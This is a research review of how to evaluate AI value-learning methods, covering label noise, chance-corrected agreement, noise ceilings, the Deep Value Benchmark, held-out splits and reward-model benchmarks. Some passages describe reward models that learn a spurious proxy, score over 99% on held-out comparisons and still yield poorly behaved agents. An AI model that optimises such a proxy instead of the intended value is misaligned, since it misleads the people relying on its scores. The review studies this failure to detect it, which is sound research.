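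A compromise would be to pay people to judge real videos by an assigned standard, such as accuracy alone, with too little time to check the facts. The judges would make realistic mistakes, and the testers could see whether a method had learned to value only accuracy or confidence as well. The testers still couldn't see how the method would handle people's own values, which people sometimes can't reconcile.

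## Are the recorded judgements sound enough to test against?

If contributors chose at random, every value-learning method would score about 50% on their judgements, and a benchmark wouldn't distinguish good methods from bad ones. Real judgements are better than random, but how much better varies a lot between datasets. Researchers can assess a dataset's judgements by asking people to judge the same thing twice, comparing different people's verdicts, and reading the dataset's contents.

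### Asking the same person twice

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as years on the waiting list, child dependants and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which came back twice with the features and patients in a different order so that people wouldn't recognise them. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time. Answers changed most often in dilemmas that set many features against each other.

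Such studies also need to catch people who aren't paying attention. A smaller study by some of the same researchers, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), included a patient whose life the transplant would shorten by a decade. Anyone who gave that patient the kidney had probably not read the question.

Preferences between chatbot answers may be less stable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. With so few comparisons, the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. People were least consistent when they had called one answer "slightly better", so the researchers tested models only on the "much better" verdicts. This makes the test less noisy but also easier, because it leaves out the close calls.

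People can change their answers without making a mistake. Some people in the kidney study relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have got tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, and Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone can't show which. Someone who always picks the patient who drank less, without reading the rest, will pass a repeat test perfectly, so consistent answers aren't necessarily good ones.

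Instability makes people harder to predict. Models' error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent reasoning both shifted than for people who were stable in both. Two benchmarks with equally difficult questions could therefore produce quite different scores if one had steadier judges.

### Agreement between people, corrected for chance

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. But two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so researchers usually report a corrected figure called kappa:

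κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Corrected for chance, the experts' agreement is (0.714 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.428, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed more about law and regulation (0.503) than about the arts (0.348).

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is much more common than the others. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, discusses this problem. Suppose two people check chatbot answers for harm and each marks 95% of them as harmless. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, so actual agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only about 0.05, and they may rarely agree about which answers are harmful. *PairPref* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which two annotators checked 400 situations for one property and both gave every situation the same label, so kappa was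 undefined. Such agreement doesn't show that people would agree about the exceptions.

Ties also complicate the figure. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.47 on pairs of answers. In 63% of disagreements between two annotators, one called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well. The researchers excluded a sixth annotator because that person agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves. Excluding such an annotator always makes the remaining labels look more reliable, even if that annotator was careful.

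Careless work is easier to find by comparing how often people agree with their own earlier labels and how often they agree with other people's. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) covers labels for the mood of tweets in 13 languages and several other collections. In all but one collection, people agreed with themselves more than with others. The exception had many poor-quality Spanish labels.

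### The noise ceiling

Suppose that for every pair of videos in a test, 73% of people prefer one video to the other. A perfect method predicts the more popular video every time and still gets 27% of the individual verdicts wrong. Its score of 73% is the noise ceiling, so a method that scores 70% is close to perfect.

If a method scores 80% on verdicts from the same population, the likely explanations are chance or leakage of test verdicts into its training data. Chance is plausible in a small test. With 100 comparisons, a perfect method would score 80% or more about 7% of the time. With 10,000, it would practically never do so.

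This ceiling applies to methods that make the same prediction for everyone. For a method that uses the judge's identity, the ceiling depends on how often people contradict themselves.

Nobody knows the true percentages in a real dataset, so researchers estimate the ceiling from a few judges per item. They often use the rate at which two people agree, but this can be too low. In the example, two random people agree only 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%, of the time, well below the ceiling of 73%. The researchers in the research-report study used the agreement rate. Their best method reached 65.7%, and they concluded that it had closed most of the gap to a limit of 71.4%. But if every pair of reports split the experts about 83 to 17, two experts would also agree 71.4% of the time, and a perfect method would predict an expert's verdict 83% of the time. The limit is 71.4% only if the experts would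 be unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others. The method may therefore have had much more room to improve than the researchers thought.

Another mistake makes the ceiling too high. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, had ten professional designers, in two groups of five, compare designs from four AI image generators. On average, 74.1% of the designers sided with the majority of their group. The team used this as the ceiling and called any accuracy above 78% suspect, most likely a sign of leakage. But the 74.1% is inflated because each designer's own vote helps decide which side is the majority. If five people each toss a coin, on average about 69% of them are on the majority side, although nobody can predict a coin toss more than half the time. The vote counts imply that two designers agreed on only about 58% of pairs. That is still more than chance, and the team's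 tests ruled out random voting on all nine criteria.

Zhu and colleagues also looked for rival camps among the designers by checking the majority votes for cycles, such as image A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Random voting would produce a cycle for about 21% of prompts, and the designers produced one for 6% to 15%, depending on the criterion. The team concluded that the designers shared a weak common taste and had no camps. But the test can't rule out camps, because if three designers always ranked the images in one order and the other two in the reverse order, there would be no cycles.

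It helps to leave each person's own answers out of the comparison when estimating the ceiling on model performance. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), the upper estimate compares each participant with an average that includes their own answers, and the lower estimate uses an average of everyone else. For *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), researchers split each item's annotators into two groups, calculated the ceiling from one group and scored the model on the other. If a model beats the ceiling, they check for leaked labels or an underestimated ceiling before considering superhuman performance.

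### How 1,079 people saw values in social media posts

People disagree even more about which values a text expresses. For *Whose Values?* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans and had 1,079 people label 5,211 of the posts. Each person rated 30 posts from 0 to 6 on how strongly they expressed each of 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list, such as humility, tradition and achievement. Raters first had some training and had to pass a short test, and a typical post had six raters. All the raters of a post about invisible disabilities agreed that it expressed concern for other people and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

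The average rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was 0.201, where 1 means they ranked the values in the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation between one person's ratings and the average of the other raters' was 0.260. These figures are low partly because of the measure, which Epstein and colleagues call extremely conservative. If two people each see only one value in a post, but different ones, they agree that 17 of the 19 values are absent, yet their correlation is about −0.05. If neither sees any value, they agree completely, but their correlation is undefined and the calculation leaves them out. Disagreement is still considerable on a simpler measure, with one person's rating differing from the average of the others by 1.1 points on the seven-point scale.

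Some of this disagreement was predictable. For 8 of the 19 values, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. A model given each person's answers to 25 calibration questions predicted that person's ratings of new posts with a correlation of 0.334, compared with 0.294 for a model that made the same predictions for everyone. Both models' predictions matched people's ratings more closely than people's ratings matched each other. Treating all the disagreement as noise would set a benchmark's ceiling too low, and good methods would be rejected for scoring suspiciously high.

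These correlations suggest that labels such as "expresses humility" would be a poor standard to test against unless the benchmark also recorded who gave each label. They don't show how noisy Tournesol's comparisons are, because recognising a value in a post is a different task from deciding whether the post deserves recommending.

### Which values the data covers

Agreement doesn't show what a dataset leaves out. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) audited the content of three datasets used to train chatbots. They derived seven categories of values from philosophy and ethics journals. Five researchers then labelled 6,501 conversations by hand, all from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers.

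| Value | What the user brought up in one example | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | Where to get a flu vaccination | 2,403 (37.0%) |
| Wisdom and knowledge | Which military branch has the most personnel | 1,999 (30.7%) |
| Duty and accountability | Robbing a dentist | 619 (9.5%) |
| Civility and tolerance | Comparing Latinos to animals | 495 (7.6%) |
| Empathy and helpfulness | Anxiety around other people | 396 (6.1%) |
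| Well-being and peace | Losing ten pounds quickly | 386 (5.9%) |
| Justice, human and animal rights | Hitting a dog | 203 (3.1%) |

The team trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on all of hh-rlhf and on two other datasets, OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons and Alpaca GPT-4. Justice and rights were the least common in each, at 1.76% of hh-rlhf, 0.17% of Alpaca and 0.04% of WebGPT. The WebGPT figure is about eight items out of 19,578. People checked 500 of the classifier's labels and found 84% correct, so a count that small could easily be wrong. The general pattern is more believable because it also appears in the hand labels.

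A rare value hardly affects a benchmark's score. If 3% of the test comparisons concern justice and rights, a method that gets every one of them wrong loses only three points. Benchmark designers could address this by reporting a separate score for each value, if each has enough comparisons.

The audit is less informative about what annotators preferred. In hh-rlhf, the chosen and rejected answers had almost identical shares of every value the team reported in detail. Wisdom and knowledge, for example, accounted for 33.84% of the chosen answers and 33.71% of the rejected ones. As the examples in the table suggest, the labels mostly reflect the topic of a conversation. Reading the answers revealed more, including several objectionable ones marked as preferred. When one user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, the preferred answer went along with the request and joked about renaming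 them. Agreement statistics wouldn't necessarily expose such entries, because annotators can agree on the less bad of two bad answers.

The five researchers had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.85 on a trial set of 200 conversations, far higher than that of the strangers who rated social media posts. The researchers had an easier task, choosing one of seven labels, and had discussed the categories at length beforehand. Such preparation can teach people to apply the same rules consistently without showing that the rules are right.

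### Quick and considered verdicts

A person who has watched 30 seconds of a lecture may rate it very differently from someone who has spent five hours checking its sources. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) wanted algorithms to predict the more careful judgement. Because careful judgements take a long time to make, they hoped to collect a few, add many quick ones, and have the algorithm learn when a quick judgement was a good guide to the careful one.

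They collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people on two tasks. In the first, people answered questions about quantities, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. In the second, they judged whether politicians' statements were true and could search the web. On the first task, people gave a probability after 15 seconds, and could revise it during the next minute and again during the three minutes after that. On the second, people had longer, up to eight minutes in all.

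The algorithms had to predict the final probabilities and were scored on average squared error. On the estimation task, always answering 50% gave an error of 0.138, and the best algorithm got 0.098. When the team removed 97% of the slow verdicts from the training data, the best error rose only to 0.112. The quick and slow verdicts were so similar that the test was too easy, so this result is only weak support for the plan.

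The best algorithm also ignored who was answering. People typically answered only five questions, and the team couldn't rule out that the most accurate two-thirds of participants were all equally skilled. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the algorithms of 2018 to learn much from the wording. Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good test. They recommended harder tasks, practice questions, many more answers per person, and richer answers than a single probability. They had also asked researchers how useful machine-learning papers were for their work, which is closer to a value judgement, but too few volunteers took part. Ought, the research organisation that helped to run the study, now lists the data-collection app as discontinued on its project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*.

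Current language models would interpret the questions far better, but there would still be only five answers per person. Later studies also suggest that extra time doesn't affect all judgements in the same way. In *Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, 2020), deliberation reduced people's belief in false headlines but not in true ones, so it improved judgements that had a factual answer. In the kidney study, people who took longer over a dilemma were slightly less consistent, even after the researchers allowed for its difficulty. How people spend the time may matter too. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators who agreed with each other re-read more often, while those who disagreed more often went back and forth between the two answers. A dataset that recorded only the time taken would not distinguish careful readers from undecided ones.

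### Should considered verdicts be the target?

One proposal in the discussion of Vendrov and Nixon's post was to train recommenders on what users think of recommendations after reflection. Rohin Shah described several ways this could go wrong. A company might pay for as many considered judgements as it could afford, perhaps thousands, and still have too few. A reward model trained on them might learn that encouraging people to do what they want is good, which could lead the system to recommend posts that encourage suicidal people to kill themselves. The judges might be unlike most users and steer the system away from the mindless fun that other people want. Or people might be bad at judging in retrospect, so that they remove everything they consider unvirtuous, find the result dull and stop using the service. Shah thought this would be a loss, because most people seem to like these services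 or feel neutral about them.

One commenter replied that "mini-publics", small representative groups of citizens who deliberate together, could set a recommender's policy, and that the recommender could favour content that bridges divides. Shah agreed that this might help but was unsure. Asking such a group about every item would cost too much, so a model would still have to predict most of its verdicts. Favouring content that bridges divides could also bury political news, which nearly always divides people, and leave the public more ignorant. The commenter who had suggested surveying Netflix's users also proposed that the company give less weight to ratings from late in a viewing session and see whether users then searched more and relied less on autoplay.

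Mini-publics are a reasonable way to address the worry about unrepresentative judges. A benchmark can also test for the problem in the suicide example by holding out some kinds of content from the training data. Excessive harshness about fun is much harder to detect. People who feel guilty about watching comedy will probably say so each time they are asked, and if most people share the guilt, they will agree with each other. The labels would then pass both a repeat test and an agreement test.

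### What more judgements can fix

Random error shrinks as judgements accumulate. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe places looked in images, and a single rating had a reliability of only 0.138. If r is that reliability and k is the number of ratings per image, the highest correlation that any model can have with the average rating is

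√(k·r/(1 + (k − 1)·r))

With the study's 7.4 ratings per image, this gives about 0.74. It would be 0.91 with 30 ratings and 0.97 with 100.

A large benchmark can rank methods correctly even when its labels are quite noisy. Suppose one method is right about people's real preferences 90% of the time and another 80%, and careless slips reverse 27% of the recorded verdicts at random. The measured scores fall to 68.4% and 63.8%. The better method still scores higher, but the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 4.6, so detecting it takes about five times as many comparisons.

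Collecting more data doesn't make up for collecting it from the wrong people. Zhu and colleagues found that HPSv2.1, a model trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated images, agreed with the majority of designers only 54.3% of the time. A small model trained on fewer than 22,000 comparisons by the designers themselves reached 61.1%.

More data also does not remove a bias that the judges share. If most contributors mistake confidence for accuracy, as Ana may have done, a method that has learned to value confidence will predict their verdicts better than one that has learned to value accuracy. The worse method then scores higher, and adding contributors with the same bias makes its lead look more certain. Fake accounts that all follow one attacker's instructions would have the same effect, and merging the verdicts would hide any minority that had judged correctly. To find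 such a bias, researchers could have specialists check the facts in a few hundred of the videos and see whether the contributors' mistakes tend to favour confident presenters.

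## Does a high score mean the value itself was learned?

In the video game CoinRun, the player has to reach a coin that is always at the right end of the level. An AI system can learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin, and nobody will notice until someone moves the coin. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for the same kind of mistake in a model that learns from people's preferences.

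Sound judgements don't prevent this, and held-out comparisons can't reveal it if they contain the same coincidence, as with the photographs of tanks. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons of simulated agents' behaviour. The models predicted new comparisons about as well as the ones they had trained on. But agents trained with these models scored poorly on the true reward, even though the models rated their behaviour above that of agents trained on the true reward. Some reward models failed to produce good behaviour despite being over 99% accurate on held-out comparisons.

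To catch such a shortcut, a test needs cases in which the value and the feature that usually accompanies it lead to different choices.

### The Deep Value Benchmark

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this kind for language models. It describes a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment options. By coincidence, all these doctors specialise in family medicine. An assistant that mistook the specialty for the patient's reason would recommend only family doctors, even when a doctor in another field explained the options just as well.

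In the benchmark, a model reads about a user's past choices between pairs of AI assistants. The user always picks the assistant with one value and one surface trait over an assistant with a rival value and the opposite trait. The final question swaps the traits, and the model must predict which assistant the user will choose. The score is the share of questions on which the model predicts that the user will follow the value.

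In one scenario, the user chooses assistants for legal work. Each time, the user picks an assistant that tries to prevent harm and sends frequent updates, rather than one that corrects past mistakes and reports only when necessary. The final choice is between an assistant that prevents harm but rarely interrupts and one that corrects mistakes and sends frequent, detailed updates. The benchmark counts the first as correct.

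The 11 values include justice and honesty, from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties, and tradition and security, from Schwartz's list. GPT-4o proposed pairs of traits, such as formal and informal address, and the team kept 20 pairs after people had rated them. The team then sampled 50 combinations of values and traits for each of eight settings, such as healthcare and finance, or 400 in total. Each combination had ten test questions, which the models answered after seeing 5, 20 or 40 examples, for a total of 12,000 questions.

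The nine models followed the value 30% of the time on average, and all scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The table also gives results from a smaller follow-up with different instructions.

| Model | Standard question | Told to follow the user's underlying values | Told to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
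| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Larger models did no better. In three of five comparisons within a model family, the smaller model followed the value more often, though the differences averaged only 0.07. Telling the models to follow the user's values raised the average from 0.30 to 0.33. Asking them to reason first lowered it to 0.25, and the team noticed that their reasoning often mentioned the surface traits. Models followed tradition 51% of the time but did worst on honesty and self-improvement.

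These models date from 2024 and early 2025. There seem to be no published results for newer ones, so the 30% figure may not apply to current systems.

### Is the value the right answer?

The examples in the legal scenario fit a user who wants frequent updates just as well as one who cares about preventing harm, so they don't show that the user cares about preventing harm. Ashkinaze and colleagues decided to count the choice that follows the value as correct, and they acknowledge that it isn't always reasonable for a model to predict that choice.

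Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the difficulty clear:

P(value | choices)/P(trait | choices) = P(value)/P(trait) × P(choices | value)/P(choices | trait)

The left side is the ratio of the two explanations' probabilities given the user's choices. The first ratio on the right is the same ratio before those choices are taken into account. The last ratio is 1 because both explanations predict every choice equally well. The examples therefore leave the ratio unchanged, and it depends only on the model's prior assumptions about why people choose AI assistants. This may be why 40 examples helped no more than 5.

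One exception would change this. Suppose a model initially assigns a probability of 70% to the trait and 30% to the value, and assumes that people act on their real reason 90% of the time. If the user once picks an assistant that prevents harm but rarely sends updates, the odds in favour of the value increase ninefold, and its probability rises from 30% to 79%. Adding one or two such examples would give the benchmark a right answer that the evidence supports. It would also test whether a method detects the exception among dozens of ordinary cases.

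The follow-up instructions partly address this objection. Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models to follow the user's underlying values whenever these conflicted with shallow preferences. This made the aim clear, yet the average rose to only 0.33. They think models struggle to infer which value explains the choices. In a separate task that stated the user's preferred value, models predicted the choice about 95% of the time. But that task showed them no earlier choices, so nothing suggested that the user might care about a trait instead.

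The checks with people have the same gap. Twenty people who were told the user's preferred value predicted the user's choice in 91% of 200 trials. Another 21 people matched the options to their intended values and traits with 98% accuracy. These results show that the options express what the team intended, but the team never asked people to do the main task, which is to read a user's past choices and answer the question with the traits swapped. If people also followed the trait 70% of the time, the models' low score would come from guessing what users want the way people ordinarily do.

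The wording may also have made the traits easier to notice than the values. A language model wrote the options under instructions that forbade naming either value but not the traits. In the legal scenario, the difference between frequent and rare updates is obvious, while both assistants sound careful about errors. A client might also have a good reason to want frequent updates, so this "shallow" preference could reflect a value such as openness.

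Guessing may not be the right baseline either. Each value appeared as both the preferred and the rejected one, which helps cancel out any general liking that models have for particular values. Ashkinaze and colleagues don't report the same balance for the traits. In 39% of ratings of the candidate traits, raters judged that many more people would prefer one trait than would prefer its opposite. A model that expects most users to want frequent updates might predict that choice whatever the examples show. Asking models the same questions without examples would show how much of the low score comes from such expectations.

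The main limitation for comparing value-learning methods is that the models only read the user's choices as examples in a prompt and aren't trained on them. The benchmark therefore measures the default guesses of already trained models. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest training as a next step. Researchers could train the same model on the same choices with several methods and compare how often each version follows the value. A difference between methods would be informative even if the ideal rate were unknown.

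Another option is to let people judge how well a model has learned their values. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a language model inferred people's values from their casual conversations with it. The participants then compared its chart of their values with one from an established psychological survey they had completed, without knowing which was which. They chose the survey's chart 75% of the time. The model was at a disadvantage on values that had never come up in conversation. People can be wrong about their own values, but their judgments at least provide a check that the benchmark's designers didn't choose.

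### Training on one value at a time

Even when training teaches a model the intended value, it may also change other values. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured these side effects in four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They started with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. These include giving honest feedback on creative work and avoiding a preachy tone.

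The team trained separate copies of each model on single values in two ways. The first was direct preference optimisation on 4,000 comparisons per value, taken from existing datasets such as hh-rlhf, UltraFeedback and Community Alignment. A language model selected pairs in which one answer clearly expressed the value better. This method covered 49 values, because the other 17 didn't appear often enough in the public data. The second was training on 5,000 written examples of good behaviour per value, which the team could generate for all 66.

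The team tested every copy on 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict. They scored each change in agreement with a value as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 scores 0.5 because it is half of the possible rise to 1, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 scores −0.5.

On average, training closed 26% to 42% of the gap for the intended value, depending on the model and training method. Other values changed less, but still considerably. For Qwen3-8B trained on comparisons, the average effect was 0.33 on the intended value and 0.18 on the others, counting increases and decreases alike. In the worst case, training on one value removed 79% of the model's agreement with another.

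These side effects followed similar patterns in all four models, but the patterns correlated more strongly between models with the same kind of training (around 0.9) than between models with different kinds (about 0.6 to 0.7). Methods that aim at the same value can therefore affect other values differently, and a benchmark that scores only the intended value would miss this. The two methods also used different data, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from the method itself.

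Liu and colleagues then tried to predict the side effects before training. The similarity between two values' descriptions had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much training on one affected the other. The best methods compared the model's internal activity when it followed or violated each value, and reached a correlation of 0.45. The limit for any such comparison was about 0.89, because a similarity score is the same in both directions and the effects of training needn't be. For example, training a model to be cautious might reduce its directness more than training it to be direct reduces its caution.

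The same internal comparisons helped predict how firmly a model would keep to several values at once. The team trained Qwen3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted a reply that violated those values into the conversation and asked the model to continue. Models trained on sets of internally similar values were more likely to return to those values (correlation 0.43). Similarity between the values' descriptions didn't reliably predict this.

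A model can learn the intended value and still show side effects. Someone who becomes more honest about other people's writing will probably also become more willing to disagree with experts, and both are on the list of 66 values. The study also relies on a language model more than its use of human preference data suggests. Qwen3.6-27B selected the comparisons, wrote the test scenarios and judged the results. If it labels blunt answers as honest, it will choose them for training and then score them highly in the test, and the trained model will appear to have learned honesty. Having people label a sample of the training comparisons and test answers would help to detect this.

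### Splitting a dataset to expose shortcuts

Researchers can look for shortcuts in an ordinary preference dataset by holding out a whole topic, a later period or a group of people for testing. A random split leaves the same coincidental correlations in the training and test sets, but these correlations may differ between the sets when the data is split in one of these ways.

Suppose people always prefer the more accurate of two videos. In most subjects, the more accurate video has the more confident presenter in 95% of pairs, but in medicine this is true of only 60%. A method that has learned to value confidence will score about 95% on a random test set drawn from the other subjects, but only 60% on medical videos that it never trained on. A method that has learned to value accuracy will do well on both.

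A fall in accuracy on the held-out topic could have other causes. Medical videos may be harder to judge, or people may care about different things in them. To check, researchers can train a second copy of the method on some of the medical comparisons and test it on the rest. If the second copy does equally badly, the topic is probably hard for the method. If it does much better, the first copy learned something that didn't carry over. Good results on a new topic are encouraging, but they can't rule out a shortcut that works there too.

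Law offers a large body of recorded judgements for such tests. *Learning Societal Values from Law* argues that AI systems should learn society's values from law because no other source is legitimate. One commenter on the idea doubted that a model of legal text would directly help with alignment, but saw a use for it as a test. Researchers could hold out every decision on one topic, or every decision after 2021, and see which training methods generalise best. They could also withhold most text about some technology, have people who know little about it give the model feedback, and then check whether the model predicts the withheld text better than those people could. This would be useful for value learning because people will often be unable to judge what a more capable system proposes.

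Splitting the data by date tests whether a method still works after circumstances have changed. In experiments with the European Court of Human Rights, a fairly simple program predicted with an average accuracy of 75% whether the court would find a violation. When it predicted later cases from earlier ones, its average accuracy was between 58% and 68%. The judges' surnames alone were enough for 65% accuracy. A program that relies on surnames may predict many verdicts without learning anything about human rights, and the surnames will become less useful for prediction as new judges join the court.

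The test material must also come from before the verdict. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, by Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, points out that most studies that claim to predict court decisions only classify judgements the court has already made. A language model's original training data may also include information about the later decisions. Researchers can avoid this by testing only on judgements made after the model's training data ends. For a video dataset, they would also need to remove view counts and comments that accumulated after the contributor's verdict. Even then, lower accuracy on later judgements may only mean that people have changed their minds.

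Testing a method on people left out of its training data shows whether it has learned something that others share or only the habits of the dataset's most active contributors. With Community Alignment, researchers could train on four countries and test on the fifth. A low score might mean that the method learned local habits, or that people in the fifth country have different values. Giving the method a few judgements from each new person would help distinguish these cases, because a method that has learned why people differ should adapt quickly. A high score could still reflect a bias that people in all five countries share.

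Researchers can test more directly for a suspected shortcut by training a method on comparisons in which the value and the surface feature favor the same option, then testing it on comparisons in which they favor different options. This applies the Deep Value Benchmark's design to real people's choices. The creative-writing dataset WritingPreferenceBench takes a related precaution by matching the two texts in each pair for length, so that a method can't succeed by picking the longer one.

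Tournesol's optional criteria could allow such a test. Researchers could find comparisons where a contributor judged one video more reliable and the other more entertaining, and see which one the contributor thought the site should recommend. A large dataset helps because these conflicts may be rare. If they made up 2% of 190,000 comparisons, there would be 3,800, though the real number could be much smaller because many contributors skip the optional criteria. Contributors may also call a video reliable because they already want to recommend it. Fact-checking a sample could reveal this.

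## Does a high score predict how a trained system behaves?

Developers normally use what a value-learning method learns to train or steer another system, such as a chatbot or a recommender. Held-out accuracy is therefore a useful guide to choosing a method only if higher-scoring methods tend to produce better-behaved systems. The most direct evidence comes from several teams that have scored reward models on a benchmark, used the same models to improve a chatbot, and compared the results.

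These teams use two tests. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. The language model doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. After many rounds, the language model may write answers that it would almost never have written at the start and that are unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

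### Seventeen reward models and one chatbot

*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, maths and safety. On most of them, a reward model has to give one correct answer a higher score than three wrong ones, so random guessing would score 25%. The team preferred tasks with checkable answers because it didn't want to prescribe subjective preferences. The benchmark's results are therefore only indirect evidence about values.

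In the best-of-N test, 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open language model. Their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. The team deliberately used a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got so many answers right that the reward model's choice hardly mattered.

The team then used 17 reward models to train Tulu by reinforcement learning. Before this training, Tulu averaged 54.1 on nine tests of skills such as maths and following instructions. The last two columns of the table use different sets of tests, so they can't be compared with each other.

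| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but weak | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

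The benchmark scores in the first row span almost 19 points, but the trained systems scored within 1.2 points of each other. The best system was trained with the reward model that had the second-lowest benchmark score, 55.5. Across these nine models, the correlation between the two sets of scores is about −0.26, which is too weak to be meaningful in such a small sample.

Across all 17 reward models, the correlation is about 0.72, but it depends heavily on the worst one, which scored 6.1 and made Tulu much worse. Without that model, the correlation falls to about 0.21. Developers can therefore use the benchmark to identify a very bad reward model, but not to choose among several decent ones. The team also reported results from the best point in each training run, so any later deterioration in the system didn't count against the reward model.

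The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among Tulu's answers, but training with them barely improved Tulu. Tulu and Llama Instruct were both built from the same Llama base model, so sharing a base model evidently wasn't enough for the training to work well. The gap remained when the team changed how strongly training penalised Tulu for moving away from its original behaviour. The team advises copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own language model, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

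The reason for the gap is unclear. These reward models could judge the answers Tulu gave at the start, but they may have been worse at judging its later answers, or they may have given its typical answers scores that were too similar. The finding is also based on only three reward models and one chatbot.

### Why an accurate reward model can be slow to train with

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that reinforcement learning depends on both the reward model's accuracy and how far apart its scores are.

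Suppose a chatbot answers a question well, passably or badly, each a third of the time. Reward model A scores these answers 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, which is the right order. Reward model B scores them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3, which reverses the last two. A simple form of reinforcement learning adjusts each answer's weight by its probability times the difference between its score and the average score. For the good answer, this adjustment is about 0.003 with A and 0.156 with B. After one step of size 1, the chance of a good answer rises from 33.3% to 33.4% with A and to 38.7% with B.

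Razin and colleagues measure this spread by the reward variance, the average squared distance between the scores and their mean, over the answers the chatbot typically gives. It is about 0.00007 for A and 0.12 for B. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times as long.

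Multiplying all of A's scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example, and Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. But a reward model can have a wide range overall and still give a particular chatbot's usual answers nearly the same score. It may use most of its range to separate sensible answers from gibberish that the chatbot never writes. This is also why the best reward model for one chatbot can be a poor one for another. Best-of-N sampling doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so A and B would both pick the good answer.

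Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B with six reward models, using the reward model ArmoRM in place of human judges. One of the six was ArmoRM with its scores squeezed together, so it ranked every pair correctly. The other five ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of Pythia's own answers correctly, but some of them improved Pythia much faster. After one pass through the training prompts, improvement correlated at 0.83 with reward variance (how spread out the scores were) and at −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers. The researchers built the squeezed model to demonstrate the effect, so these figures don't show how often it matters in practice. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, because systems trained with a less accurate reward model stop improving sooner and may get worse.

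Some reward model errors even help training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) consider a chatbot that often gives a mediocre answer and very rarely the best one. If the mediocre answer gets a fairly good score, training makes the chatbot give it almost every time, and the chatbot can then take an extremely long time to find the best answer. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a very low score avoids this delay.

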